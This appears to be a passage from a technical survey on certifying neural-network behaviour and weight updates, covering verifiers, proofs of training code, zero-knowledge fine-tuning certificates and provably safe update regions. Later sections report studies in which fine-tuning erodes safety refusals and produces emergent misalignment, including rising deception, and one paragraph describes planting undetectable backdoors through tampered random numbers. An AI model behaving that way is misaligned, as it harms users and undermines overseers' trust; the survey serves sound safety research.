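Other methods bound how often a language model breaks a rule. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) describes one of these, BEAVER, which Suresh and colleagues introduced in 2025. BEAVER gives guaranteed bounds on how often a model's outputs satisfy a constraint, such as following a required format, leaking no personal data or containing no vulnerable code.

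The constraint has to be prefix-closed, which means that if a text satisfies it, so does every beginning of that text. Once an output breaks the constraint, adding more text can't repair it, so a search can add up probabilities without generating every text. Suppose a search has found complete, acceptable outputs with a total probability of 0.90 and beginnings that already break the constraint with a total of 0.02. The remaining 0.08 is unexplored, so the probability of an acceptable output is between 0.90 and 0.98. Further searching narrows this range, and there is no sampling error because the probabilities come directly from the model.

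Bounds like these are closer to claims about conduct than robustness proofs are, but they hold only for the specified prompts or distribution of prompts. They also require a program that can recognise a violation, and a leaked phone number is easier to recognise than a misleading answer.

Moon and Varshney also describe two statistical methods. C³LLM computes confidence intervals for the risk of failure in multi-turn conversations, and Lumos provides a language for specifying distributions of prompts and certifying models on them. Statistical certificates depend on sampling. For example, if 300 randomly drawn conversations contain no failure, one can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. A service with a million conversations a day could still have thousands of failures a day.

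### Real numbers and floating-point numbers

Many verifiers reason about real numbers, so floating-point arithmetic can break their proofs as it broke the one-line wrapper's. It doesn't take a NaN, because rounding can be enough. Consider

f(x) = ReLU(x + 100,000,000) − 100,000,000

for x from 0 to 5. Over the real numbers f(x) = x, so f(x) ≤ 5 is a theorem. In 32-bit arithmetic, however, neighbouring numbers around 100 million are 8 apart. At x = 5 the sum rounds up to 100,000,008, and the network returns 8. Few trained networks have weights like these, but somebody who wanted to defeat a verifier could choose them deliberately.

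Ordinary rounding errors are much smaller and matter mainly when an output is very close to the limit, but they still caused trouble for the competition. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that met the specification to within a small tolerance, so one tool could prove the exact property while another found a counterexample only to the relaxed version, and both answers could count as correct. Under the 2026 rules, a counterexample's input must meet the specification exactly. If the output misses by no more than 0.0001, the tool is not penalized, but its counterexample cannot overturn another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that their reference run also uses floating-point arithmetic, so borderline verdicts can still depend on the software and hardware.

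A verifier can allow for rounding by widening its bounds at every step. PyRAT's developers say their tool is sound for floating-point arithmetic when it runs on a CPU. That claim doesn't cover quantization, which stores the weights with fewer bits to save memory. Quantization changes the weights, so a certificate for the original network doesn't apply to the compressed copy without a separate bound on the resulting error.

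### A finished certificate after one update

Training changes the weights too. Suppose the earlier example has two output weights, so that y = a·ReLU(x) + b·ReLU(−x), and the property is y ≤ 1.2. With a = b = 1, interval analysis gives an upper bound of 2 over the whole input range, which is too high to prove the property. Splitting the range at 0 lowers the bound to 1 on each half, so the two halves form the certificate.

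Now suppose an update changes a to 1.1 and b to 0.95. The old limits are out of date, but the tool can reuse the split. Recomputing the limits on the two halves gives 1.1 and 0.95, so the property still holds, and the tool doesn't have to try the whole range again or search for a place to split. If a had risen to 1.25, the property would be false at x = 1, and reusing the split could not prove it.

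*Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* reuses earlier splits in this way. If every split produces two cases, a certificate with n final cases involved n − 1 failed attempts at larger ones. The basic version starts from the final cases and skips those attempts, which saves just under half of the bound computations. The saving can be larger if choosing the splits took a lot of computation, or disappear if the update leaves more ReLUs undecided and the tool has to split further.

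An update can also make verification harder without changing what the network does. ReluSplitter, a program used for one of the competition's benchmarks, rewrites a network so that it computes the same function but has more undecided ReLUs. SuperSimple solved 43% of the instances in that benchmark, while α,β-CROWN solved all of them.

Reuse also requires a finished certificate. The 2,994 timeouts on the six image classifiers took about 35 days of computing time in total without producing a result, so an incremental verifier would have no completed proof to start from in those cases. A developer who releases a new version only every few months might accept that much computing time, but it would be much harder to accept for a system that keeps learning while people use it.

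Each compact proof combines a calculation with a general argument that, for any weights, the result is a valid lower bound on the accuracy of the network with those weights. After an update, Gross and colleagues would only need to repeat the calculation, and 2²⁵ operations take a modern computer well under a second. The bound can stay useful when the weights change, since its standard deviation across the 151 transformers was only about 0.9 percentage points. But all of these transformers had learned the same algorithm. If further training taught one to output the smallest number instead, the argument would still be valid, but the calculation could return at most about 0.000004, the share of inputs whose four numbers are all equal.

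## Proofs about training code and training runs

The program that updates the weights usually stays the same from one update to the next, so a proof about it does not need rechecking after each update. Such a proof is useful because errors in the program are easy to miss. A wrong gradient can make training stall, but so can noisy data, a poor choice of model or numerical instability. *Developing Bug-Free Machine Learning Systems With Formal Mathematics* (Selsam, Liang and Dill, 2017) mentions a fault in Theano, an early deep-learning library, that made one model's loss diverge in the middle of training. The developers agreed that the cause was probably a bug only after running various experiments and comparing the results with those of other systems.

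### Unbiased gradients in Certigrad

Selsam and colleagues wrote a training system called Certigrad in an early version of Lean and proved its gradient code correct. A small example from their paper shows how a proof exposes a bug. The softplus function is log(1 + eˣ), and a programmer writes its derivative as 1/(1 + eˣ). At x = 0 this gives 0.5, which is right, so a test at that point would pass. In Lean, the programmer expands the definitions and applies the rules of calculus, which leaves this equation to prove:

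1/(1 + eˣ) = eˣ/(1 + eˣ)

The equation is false for every x except 0, so the proof can't be finished. The equation's right-hand side is the code the programmer should have written.

Certigrad trains networks that draw random numbers as they run. For such a network the loss is an average over all possible draws, but the code computes a gradient from only one. The main theorem is

E[bprop(g, θ, X)] = ∇E[cost(g, X)]

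where g is the network's computation graph, X stands for the values at its nodes and E for the average over the draws. The gradient from a single draw may be far off, but the average over all draws is exactly the true gradient. Statisticians call such an estimate unbiased.

The theorem has four conditions: the graph is well formed, the required derivatives exist, the integrals in the statement exist, and differentiating before or after integrating gives the same result. Selsam and colleagues found these conditions because they couldn't complete the proof without them. The proof attempt also exposed two errors in a short piece of code that stores intermediate results for reuse.

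Certigrad's proof takes the basic facts of calculus as axioms, which is risky because an axiom such as x/x = 1, without the condition that x is not 0, is enough to prove that 0 = 1. The theorem is also about real numbers, while the running system uses floating-point numbers and an unverified library, Eigen, for matrix operations. With Eigen, Certigrad took only 7% longer than TensorFlow for each pass through the training data.

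### TorchLean's theorem about backpropagation

TorchLean draws its calculus from Mathlib, a library of mathematics that Lean has checked from the definitions up. Its main theorem concerns backpropagation, the standard method for computing gradients, which starts at the output and works backwards through the operations that produced it. George and colleagues represent a network as a graph G in which each node is one operation, such as a matrix multiplication or a ReLU, and no operation depends on its own result. The theorem is

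bp(G, x, s) = (DG(x))ᵀ s

Here x contains all the inputs, including the weights, and DG(x) is the Jacobian, the table of how fast each output changes with each input. The vector s, called the seed, selects the combination of outputs to differentiate. For a single loss, s is 1 and the right-hand side is the gradient.

The theorem holds under three hypotheses:

- Every operation in G receives arrays of the shapes it expects.
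- The numbers are real numbers.
- Each operation in G has a derivative rule that is proved correct.

Training code has a regular structure that trained weights lack, so the proof can use induction on the computation graph. If backpropagation is correct for the operations so far, the chain rule shows that it is still correct after one more is added. The same proof therefore covers a graph with any number of operations.

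The induction has to account for variables that are used more than once, and mishandling them is a real bug. If a program computes w² as w × w, it uses w twice. Each use contributes w to the derivative, and backpropagation has to add the contributions to get 2w. Code that overwrites the first contribution with the second returns w, half the correct derivative. Because the sign is still right, training with it might still lower the loss.

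ReLU has no derivative at 0, so it doesn't meet the third hypothesis everywhere. George and colleagues prove a version of the theorem for a particular input x, with the extra condition that no ReLU receives exactly 0. At 0 the code returns a fixed value, but they don't claim that it is a derivative. Backpropagation's result can differ from the true derivative there even when the function as a whole is smooth. For example, ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) equals x, so its derivative is 1 everywhere, but backpropagation returns 0 at x = 0 if the code uses the common convention that ReLU has slope 0 at 0.

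A program can also find such conditions automatically. *Automatic Certified Differentiation in Lean* (Shahin, October 2026) introduced a command that takes a function and returns its derivative, a domain on which the derivative is valid, and a proof for Lean's kernel to check. Given log(3/x), it returns −1/x with the condition that x is not 0. It handled all 500 randomly generated test functions, with a median time of 0.18 seconds. But it accepts only functions of one variable, so it cannot yet produce the gradient of a network with many weights.

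### The bugs that these proofs exclude

A proof that the gradient code is correct rules out wrong signs, transposed matrices, missing chain-rule terms and overwritten contributions. TorchLean also makes an array's shape part of its type, so Lean rejects a program that pairs a block of weights with a gradient of a different shape.

Some shape errors are harder to see because they produce no error message. A classifier with ten classes adds a list of ten biases, one per class, to its scores. If a batch contains ten examples, code that mistakenly adds one bias per example also runs. TorchLean requires the programmer to write out how the list expands to fit the batch, which makes the mistake visible.

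A causal mask hides later words from a language model that is learning to predict the next word. If the mask fails to hide them, the model can copy the next word during training, and its loss will be misleadingly low. TorchLean makes the mask part of the definition of attention, so a faster implementation that drops the mask does not match the definition.

Numerical errors don't occur over the real numbers, so they need a different kind of proof. Computing log(e¹⁰⁰ + 1) directly in 32-bit arithmetic fails because e¹⁰⁰ exceeds the largest finite number in that format. George and colleagues include a bit-by-bit model of 32-bit arithmetic that reproduces this failure.

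### The parts of a training step that remain unproved

Several parts of a training step have to be correct, including the gradient. The table gives the status of each in TorchLean.

| Part of the step | Status |
|---|---|
| Gradient of a supported graph, over real numbers | Proved |
| Translation of a program into a graph | Proved for a restricted class of programs |
| 32-bit arithmetic | Proved consistent with a rounding model, for runs without overflow or NaN |
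| Match between that arithmetic and the hardware | Assumed |
| GPU kernels | Tested or assumed |
| Optimiser, which applies the gradient to the weights | No theorem listed |
| Data, loss and starting weights | Chosen by the user |

The lack of a theorem about the optimiser matters because an optimiser that added the gradient instead of subtracting it would push the loss up, and the backpropagation theorem would still be true.

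The supported graphs include matrix multiplication, convolution, softmax and some attention blocks, but not a full GPT-style model or the masked blocks used to build one. TorchLean can still run examples of them.

TorchLean can also check properties of trained networks, but its results are far behind those of the verifiers in the competition. For a linear classifier of 8 × 8 images of digits, a Lean program certified 318 of 360 test images as robust to small changes. The classifier labels 349 of the 360 correctly. On 30 instances from a benchmark with a larger network, interval bounds in Lean proved none and linear bounds proved 6. An optimised bound method running outside Lean reported 13, but those results count as verified only if Lean replays the evidence.

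Even the 6 are weaker than theorems. For speed, the checker used the computer's ordinary floating-point numbers, whose values Lean's kernel cannot reason about. A Lean program ran and accepted the bounds, so its arithmetic has to be trusted.

Using the proved arithmetic instead is very slow. George and colleagues tested it on the refinement stage of a method for designing controllers. This stage searches for inputs that break a stability condition. PyTorch took about 0.015 seconds, while TorchLean with its bit-by-bit arithmetic took about 1,212 seconds, roughly 80,000 times as long. The workloads differ too much for an exact comparison with Certigrad's 7%, but the main reason for the contrast is clearly that Certigrad left the arithmetic to an unproved library.

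### One proved program, many networks

Even if all the gaps in the table were closed, the proof would apply to every training run, including the bad ones, because the data, the loss and the starting weights are inputs to the program. For example, the backpropagation theorem holds for a poisoned batch of examples and for a loss that rewards harmful answers.

Training the toy network f(x) = wx to output 2 at x = 1 pushed w past the limit of 1. The same code would have kept w below that limit if the desired output had been 0.5.

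The choice of loss can have the same effect when the data stays fixed. Suppose three examples at x = 1 have desired outputs 0.6, 0.6 and 2.4. The squared loss is smallest at the mean of these outputs, w = 1.2, which is over the limit. The absolute error is smallest at their median, w = 0.6, which is under the limit.

Even with the same data and loss, the outcome can depend on the random seed that sets the starting weights. For example, a network might compute y = a·ReLU(x) + b·ReLU(−x) and train only on examples with x = 1 and desired output 1. Training moves a to 1 but never changes b, because ReLU(−1) is 0 and so the correct gradient for b is 0. The trained network's output at x = −1 is therefore the starting value of b. Starting values of 0.5 and 1.5 both give networks that fit the data perfectly, but only the first keeps this output under a limit of 1.2.

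For very simple learners, a proof about the training code can also cover the result of training. In *Verification of ML Systems via Reparameterization* (2020), Tristan, Tassarotti and colleagues distinguish failures caused by insufficient data, a flawed algorithm and faulty code. They use Lean to prove a classic theorem about decision stumps, which classify a number by comparing it with a threshold.

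In the standard argument, the learner receives n numbers, labelled "yes" if they are at or below an unknown threshold, and uses the largest "yes" as its threshold. All its mistakes then lie between its threshold and the true one. For its error rate to be above 1%, none of the n numbers can have come from a region that contains 1% of the probability. The chance of that is at most 0.99ⁿ, which is below 5% once n reaches 299.

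This guarantee covers every run on a fresh sample, so it still applies after retraining, though up to one run in 20 may fail by chance. It requires that future inputs come from the same distribution as the training data and that some threshold explains the labels. For a language model, nobody knows a comparably simple family of functions that contains the right one.

### Certificates for a declared kind of update

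A theorem about training code doesn't show an outsider who receives the finished model whether the developer ran that code, or on what inputs. Cryptography can help. In *Fine-Tuning Integrity*, Shang, Yu and Chen (2026) consider a company that fine-tunes a trusted base model and wants to keep the new weights secret. The company publishes a commitment, a short string that fixes the weights without revealing them. It then gives a zero-knowledge proof that the difference Δ between the new and old weights stays within an agreed limit. The proof reveals nothing else about the weights.

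Shang and colleagues treat three kinds of limit:

- **Norm:** the square root of the sum of the squared changes is at most ε.
- **Rank:** Δ is a sum of at most r matrices, each of which is a column multiplied by a row. LoRA, a popular method of cheap fine-tuning, produces updates of this form.
- **Sparsity:** at most k weights changed.

The rank certificate shows how a short proof can cover a large matrix. The company turns Δ into a polynomial in two variables and commits to r pairs of one-variable polynomials whose products should add up to it. The verifier checks whether the polynomial for Δ and the sum of the products are equal at a random point. If the rank of Δ is greater than r, they are different polynomials, so they rarely agree there. If the point's coordinates are drawn from a set of at least 2²⁵⁶ numbers, the chance of a false pass is below 2⁻²⁴³.

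The sparsity certificate also uses a random check. The company commits to a list of at most k changes, and the verifier tests whether a random weighted sum of those changes matches the same sum over all the weights.

Shang and colleagues tried the method on GPT-2 after fine-tuning it with rank-8 LoRA.

| Weights | Limit | Blocks | Proof size | Time to verify | Time to prove |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
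| Attention | rank 8 | 48 | 106 KB | 0.96 ms | 1.4 min |
| Feedforward | norm 3.0 | 24 | 1.6 MB | 9.4 ms | 4.6 min |
| Token embedding | 200 changes | 1 | 30 KB | 0.10 ms | 12.4 s |
| Total | | 73 | 1.7 MB | 10.5 ms | 6.2 min |

Sending the full difference would take 216 MB and reveal the weights. Groth16, a general-purpose proof system, produces a 192-byte proof for the norm limit, but in the paper's comparison it took about 11 hours for one 4096 × 4096 block, against 19 seconds for the specialised method. The prototype simulates part of the cryptography, so these times are better evidence of how running time grows than of how long a deployed system would take.

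The norm certificate has a more serious problem. It adds up all the weight changes with random plus and minus signs, repeats this 40 times, and accepts if every total is below a threshold, which is about 4.4ε with the paper's settings. If the company changes one weight by 4ε and leaves the rest alone, every total is 4ε or −4ε, so the test always accepts, although the norm is four times the limit. Under the stated theorem, an update with a norm above about 1.35ε should pass with a probability of at most 0.5%. The proof seems to go wrong by using an upper bound on the probability of a large total where it needs a lower bound.

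The reported experiment doesn't fit the threshold either. Shang and colleagues applied updates with norm 1.5ε, spread evenly over the weights, and the test rejected 498 of 500. At a threshold of 4.4ε, the test should have rejected about one in eight. A looser guarantee can probably be proved, but with these settings it could not be tighter than 4.4ε.

They also claim that without some structure in the update, a proof must grow at least in proportion to the number of weights n. This lower bound covers only proofs that hold against a cheater with unlimited computing power, so it doesn't rule out short proofs like Groth16's. Their argument assumes it is hard to distinguish an update that changed at most a share α of the weights from one that changed at least 3α, but sampling does this easily. If α is 10%, then among 100 weights chosen at random, about 10 or fewer will have changed in the first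 case and about 30 or more in the second, however large the model is. The argument therefore doesn't establish the bound, although counting the changes exactly may still require long proofs.

### Proofs of a whole training run

A zero-knowledge proof of training proves something stronger than a limit on Δ. It shows that a stated training program, run from committed starting weights on committed data, produced the committed final weights. This fixes the choices that TorchLean leaves to the user, even if the verifier never sees them.

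A proof about a training run takes much more computation than a proof about the resulting update, because it has to account for the run's arithmetic. Checking the norm of an update to GPT-2 takes one multiplication for each of its 124 million weights. Training on one token takes about three per weight, one in the forward pass and two in the backward pass. A run on a million tokens therefore needs about three million times as many multiplications as the norm check.

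In the Groth16 comparison, Shang and colleagues report 42 minutes for a block of about a million weights, with one multiplication per weight. At that speed, proving a GPT-2 update on a single token would take roughly ten days. Proof systems designed for neural networks can be much faster by exploiting the structure of matrix multiplication, but proving a real run would still take a long time because it has so many tokens.

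The proof also needs exact arithmetic. Rounding makes the result of a long sum depend on the order of the additions, and some GPU operations add in an order that varies from run to run. The same program with the same data and seed can therefore give slightly different weights. A developer would have to fix the order, or prove a separate run in another number format and release the weights from that run.

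If the developer has the resources to produce it, a proof of training provides evidence that cannot be obtained by inspecting the weights. In one of the undetectable backdoors described by Goldwasser and colleagues, the trainer tampers with the random numbers used to set a hidden layer's weights. A proof that those numbers came from a public random source would rule out that attack. It would not rule out a backdoor that the network learned from the data, unless the verifier also had evidence about the data.

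### From a small change in weights to a change in outputs

A limit on Δ would be more useful for safety if small changes in the weights caused only small changes in behaviour. Shang and colleagues give the basic inequality: if the norm of Δ is at most ε, the output changes by at most Lε, where L depends on the network. They warn that this bound can be conservative, and a simple calculation shows how conservative.

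Suppose a network has 12 layers, each a matrix of norm 2 followed by a ReLU. Each matrix can at most double the length of a vector, and a ReLU never increases the distance between two vectors. Now suppose we add a matrix of norm 0.01 to the matrix in layer k.

1. The earlier k − 1 layers can stretch the input x to a length of at most 2ᵏ⁻¹‖x‖.
2. The change in layer k therefore moves that layer's output by at most 0.01 × 2ᵏ⁻¹‖x‖.
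3. The remaining 12 − k layers can stretch this difference by a factor of at most 2¹²⁻ᵏ.

Multiplying these together gives a bound of 2¹¹ × 0.01 × ‖x‖, or about 20 times the length of the input, whichever layer changed. If all 12 layers change by 0.01, the bound is about 253 times the length of the input.

The bound is large because it assumes that every layer stretches the difference as much as it can. If the layers stretched x itself that much, the output would have length 4,096‖x‖, and a movement of 20‖x‖ would be only 0.5% of that. In a network whose outputs are about as long as its inputs, the update could replace the output with almost anything and still satisfy the bound. To guarantee a movement of at most 0.01‖x‖ in this example, the change in the one layer would have to be below 0.000005. The GPT-2 experiment allowed changes with a norm of up to 3.0 in each feedforward block, and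 the actual changes had norms between 0.3 and 2.9.

Designers can improve the bound by keeping the norm of every layer at or below 1. The change of 0.01 then moves the output by at most 0.01‖x‖. This limit on the norms restricts what the network can learn. Attention needs separate treatment because it multiplies quantities that both depend on the input.

Limits on rank and sparsity do not bound the output, since the company can make a single changed weight as large as it likes. Even a small change can break a property. The toy network's update from w = 0.9 to 1.12 changes one weight and has rank 1 and a norm of 0.22, yet it makes f(x) ≤ 1 false. Shang and colleagues accept that their method limits how the weights change, not how the model behaves, and they recommend testing the behaviour as well.

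A sound norm certificate could still be useful when combined with a locally invariant domain. The toy network's domain is 0.8 to 1, so a company that fine-tuned it from w = 0.9 would only have to prove that it had changed w by at most 0.1, and could keep the new weight secret. For a large network, the certified domain may be too narrow to contain a useful update.

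## Experiments on weight updates, with and without certificates

Limiting how far a language model's weights move does little to help predict how the model will behave afterwards. Researchers have therefore mostly studied the effects of updates by experiment, fine-tuning a model on one kind of data and testing it on another. They have found large side effects, which any certificate for weight updates would have to rule out.

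### Safety training lost through harmless data

Developers train chatbots to refuse harmful requests, and customers often fine-tune them on their own data. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) reports an early test of whether the models still refuse afterward. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of ordinary instructions and answers. They also fine-tuned Llama-2 on LLaVA-Instruct, which includes images. The table gives the rate of harmful replies to harmful instructions, as judged by GPT-4, before and after one pass through the data.

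| Model | Data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

The instructions that preceded each conversation were the same before and after the weight update, so they can't explain the difference. Poorly chosen training settings can't explain it either, at least for Llama-2, because those runs used the officially recommended batch size and learning rate. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally made the damage worse.

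These models are old, but *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) still treats the effect as established and notes that the choice of harmless examples matters.

### Emergent misalignment

In 2025 Betley and colleagues reported an effect now called emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The model then gave misaligned answers to questions on other subjects.

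*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reproduced the result and showed that it doesn't depend on code. For each of several subjects, GPT-4o wrote 6,000 questions along with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. Fine-tuning on any set of wrong answers made the model broadly misaligned. The subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than the obviously wrong ones, which makes the problem harder to catch by reading the training data.

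*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) repeated the insecure-code experiment on GPT-4o and found more misalignment on all six of its tests. Deception rose by 23.1 percentage points and misalignment on a general alignment test by 13.4. The researchers then trained models from four other families, with 4 billion to 671 billion weights, on both insecure and secure code. The secure code was a control to separate the effect of the flaws from the effect of fine-tuning on code at all. They trained each model with two random seeds and called the effect consistent only if it was statistically significant for both.

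Some models seem to resist emergent misalignment. Earlier work cited in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* found none in Qwen3-32B after training on insecure code. Models that started out better aligned tended to lose more alignment (a correlation of −0.60), but this may only reflect a general sensitivity to fine-tuning, and models that start near the top of a scale also have more room to drop.

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data, which raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7%. The researchers then tried to correct the model by adjusting its internal activations towards honesty. Two versions of this method raised its score on an honesty test above that of the original model but left misaligned rates of 24.2% and 20.8%, which a developer who tested only honesty would have missed.

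The training loss does not reveal misalignment either. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the learning schedule to look for a run that fitted the narrow data equally well but stayed better aligned elsewhere, and found no strong example. Misalignment varied across test questions, and the model's activations on a question before fine-tuning partly predicted how aligned its answer would be afterwards. Such predictions could help developers choose what to test, but they do not guarantee how the model will behave.

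### Safe updates for any new data

A guarantee would have to hold before anyone has seen the new data. Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, define one using a score φ(θ, x, y), which measures how badly a network with weights θ does on input x when the right answer is y. In their experiments the average of φ is the error rate. An update mechanism M takes the current weights and a new dataset D′ and returns a change to the weights. It is δ-safe if

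for all D′: E[φ(θ + M(θ, D′), x, y)] ≤ δ

where E is the average over examples of the old task. With δ = 0.1, the updated network must still get at least 90% of the old task right, even if an attacker chose the new data. The definition sets no standard for the new task, so a mechanism that never changes the weights is δ-safe as long as the current weights meet the limit.

To allow real learning, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues look for a connected locally invariant domain T. The specification is that the average of φ stays at or below δ. Projection then makes any update safe by replacing the proposed weights with the nearest point in T. If T is a box, with a lower and an upper limit for each weight, projection moves each out-of-range weight to its nearest limit. Projecting after every gradient step makes it possible to optimize the weights within the box.

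The projection constrains weights in the same way that min(f(x), 1) constrains outputs. The proof depends only on T, so it needs no assumptions about the data or the training algorithm. The projection also adds no computation when the finished network runs, whereas an output wrapper must run on every call. The certificates of Shang and colleagues limit the size or form of an update, while membership in T limits the update's effect on the chosen score.

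### A box for two weights

Consider the network f(x) = w₂·ReLU(w₁x), with inputs from 0 to 1 and both weights at 0.9. The property is f(x) ≤ 1, and it holds because the largest output is 0.81. To certify a box that lets each weight range from 0.8 to 1.0, we can use the same interval arithmetic that verifiers apply to inputs:

1. The product w₁x is between 0 and 1.
2. ReLU leaves those limits unchanged.
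3. Multiplying by w₂ gives an output between 0 and 1.

Every network in the box therefore has the property. Suppose training proposes the weights (1.05, 0.7). The network's largest output is then 0.735, so it is safe, but both weights are outside the box. Projection moves them to (1.0, 0.8), which raises the largest output to 0.8. If the new task requires an output of 0.735 at x = 1, projection makes the network less accurate without making it safer.

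The box is smaller than it needs to be, which is part of the trouble. The certificate remains valid with both lower limits set to 0, and the projection would then stop at (1.0, 0.7).

The shape of the box also affects which safe weights it includes. For positive weights, the property holds exactly when w₁w₂ ≤ 1, and a box can't follow that curved boundary. A box that allows w₁ from 0 to 1.1 and w₂ from 0 to 0.9 is also safe, since 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99. It contains (1.05, 0.7) but leaves out (0.95, 1.0), which the first box allows.

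### Searching for a large region

With millions of weights, finding the best box exactly is intractable. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues use a primal-dual search, which adjusts the box and a penalty in turn. If α lists the limits of the box T(α), and |T(α)| is its size, the search works with

L(α, λ) = |T(α)| + λ(δ − average worst-case φ)

The worst case for each example comes from interval bounds over all weights in the box. The search changes α to increase L, which favours larger boxes. It raises the penalty λ when the worst case exceeds δ and lowers it when the worst case is below δ.

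Suppose the two toy weights share an upper limit u. Their worst output is u², so L = u + λ(1 − u²). When λ = 0, the box keeps growing. Once u passes 1, λ rises until shrinking the box increases L. The equilibrium is at u = 1 and λ = 0.5.

The paper's update rules have both signs reversed for this formula. They would be right for −L, so this is probably a notation error. The error can't make a certificate false, because a separate calculation checks the box after the search. A bad search only produces a smaller or less useful box. The search uses the probability that the network gives to the right answer, which changes smoothly with the weights, while the final check uses true accuracy.

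A smaller box can be better than the largest one. In one run, the boxes that left the most room for learning the next task appeared early in the search. Later growth seems to have gone mainly to weights that hardly affected the output, while the weights that the next task needed had very narrow ranges. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues therefore save several boxes during the search, so that they can choose the one nearest to a proposed update or the one that gives the lowest loss on the new data.

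After several tasks, the weights must lie in the intersection of all the tasks' boxes. If the first task allows w₁ from 0.8 to 1.0 and the second allows 0.9 to 1.1, only 0.9 to 1.0 remains. Each new task can only shrink the range. Developers who keep examples from the old tasks can avoid this shrinkage by computing a new box around the current weights.

### What the certified updates achieved

The experiments covered small image classifiers and classifiers built on top of language models.

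| Experiment | Weights free to change | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Split-MNIST | All, in a network with two convolutional layers and one dense layer | Five pairs of handwritten digits |
| Split-CIFAR10 | The final classifier of a ResNet18 image network | Five pairs of image classes |
| Hate speech | One linear layer | Jigsaw comments, then one of five other datasets |
| Sentiment | One linear layer | English text, then other languages |

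Split-MNIST had three versions. In the easiest, the network was given the pair of digits each image came from, and all the methods learned new pairs while staying accurate on old ones. Of the other two, one required classifying digits as odd or even, and the other required identifying the digit among all those seen so far. Accuracy fell as tasks accumulated, but the certified method stayed competitive with methods without guarantees. On the animal-or-vehicle version of Split-CIFAR10, the certified method was more accurate than those methods, although its certified minimum accuracy was below their measured accuracy.

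Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues give these results in charts, without exact figures. *Continual Learning with Guarantees via Weight Interval Constraints* (2022), which describes an earlier system called InterContiNet, shows more clearly how far a certified minimum can fall below measured accuracy. In one test on pictures of clothing, the network reached 95.3% accuracy on its first task. The strictest setting guaranteed that this accuracy would stay at or above 90.5%. A loose setting guaranteed only about 5%, but the measured accuracy still stayed above 90% through all the later tasks.

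A certified region can also make the next task hard to learn. In a two-task version of the hardest Split-MNIST setting, a network confined to an ordinary region averaged only 20% accuracy on the second pair of digits. Freezing the 5% of weights that mattered most to the first task raised this to 39%, with large differences between runs. When Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues used a sample of the second task's data to decide which 82.5% of the weights to freeze, accuracy rose to 73%. The guarantee holds without any knowledge of the next task, but such knowledge often seems necessary to learn that task well.

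Computing time was a smaller problem. Training on two Split-MNIST tasks took 43 seconds with the certified method, including 13 seconds to find the region, compared with 16 seconds with ordinary gradient descent.

For hate speech, the researchers used five embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers, and trained only a linear layer on top. The certificate covered the average of two accuracies on Jigsaw comments, one for hateful comments and one for harmless ones. After updates on the other datasets, Jigsaw accuracy stayed above nontrivial certified limits. Accuracy on the new data ranged from slightly worse than a comparison model's to equal or better. The sentiment results were similar.

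Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues call these results the first empirical evidence that formal guarantees against forgetting or lost alignment can work in real language-model applications. That claim needs a large qualification, because the embedding models never changed. In the experiments on emergent misalignment, fine-tuning changed the model that writes the answers.

Retraining only the last linear layer makes the bounds much tighter. The layer's inputs stay fixed, so interval arithmetic gives the exact worst case for each example. The bound on average accuracy can still be too pessimistic, because different examples may have different worst weights. Suppose a classifier answers yes when wz ≥ 0, and yes is correct for both z = 1 and z = −1. Every w classifies at least one of them correctly, so accuracy is at least 50%. But if w can range from −0.1 to 0.1, each example has a w in that range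 that misclassifies it, so the certificate guarantees only 0%.

The main text and the appendix differ on how much of the CIFAR network could change. The main text describes a single linear layer, which for ten classes would have about 5,000 of ResNet18's roughly 11 million weights. The appendix describes a small network with more than one layer.

### The data behind a certificate

The definition of a δ-safe update covers a whole distribution of examples, but a computer can check only a sample. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues account for this with Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average is likely to be from the true one. For N independent examples and a score between 0 and 1, the required margin is √(ln(1/β)/(2N)), where β is the accepted risk of error. At 95% confidence, the margin is 3.9 percentage points for 1,000 examples and 1.2 for 10,000. One sample can cover every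 network in a box because the calculation uses each example's worst case over the box.

The inequality holds only if the sample had no influence on the choice of box. The paper specifies examples held out from training, but its algorithm uses the same dataset for training and for the search, and the paper describes no separate set for the final certificate. If the search widens the box until accuracy on the examples it uses barely meets the requirement, accuracy on fresh examples will tend to be slightly lower. The worst-case bounds are still valid for the examples in the calculation, but the procedure as written doesn't justify the claimed confidence about the distribution.

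Setting aside fresh examples would fix this. Developers who want to choose freely among several certified boxes also need a larger margin, because each extra box is another chance to pass by luck. The Split-CIFAR10 settings allow up to 100 saved boxes, which would raise the margin for 1,000 examples from 3.9 to 6.2 points. When the method uses stored examples, it draws only 200 per task, so even one box would need a margin of 8.7 points.

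InterContiNet has a similar weakness, which its developers acknowledge: they compute its guarantees on the training set.

### Average accuracy and deep networks

Even with fresh data, the certificate covers only average performance, as the compact proofs did. An update could get every example in a rare dialect wrong and still pass. A certificate for Jigsaw also covers only comments drawn from the same distribution as Jigsaw's.

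To rule out emergent misalignment, for example, a developer would need φ to score whole replies to a very broad range of questions. GPT-4 scored the replies in the 2023 experiment, so a certificate based on the same score would need useful bounds through both the model that writes the reply and the model that judges it.

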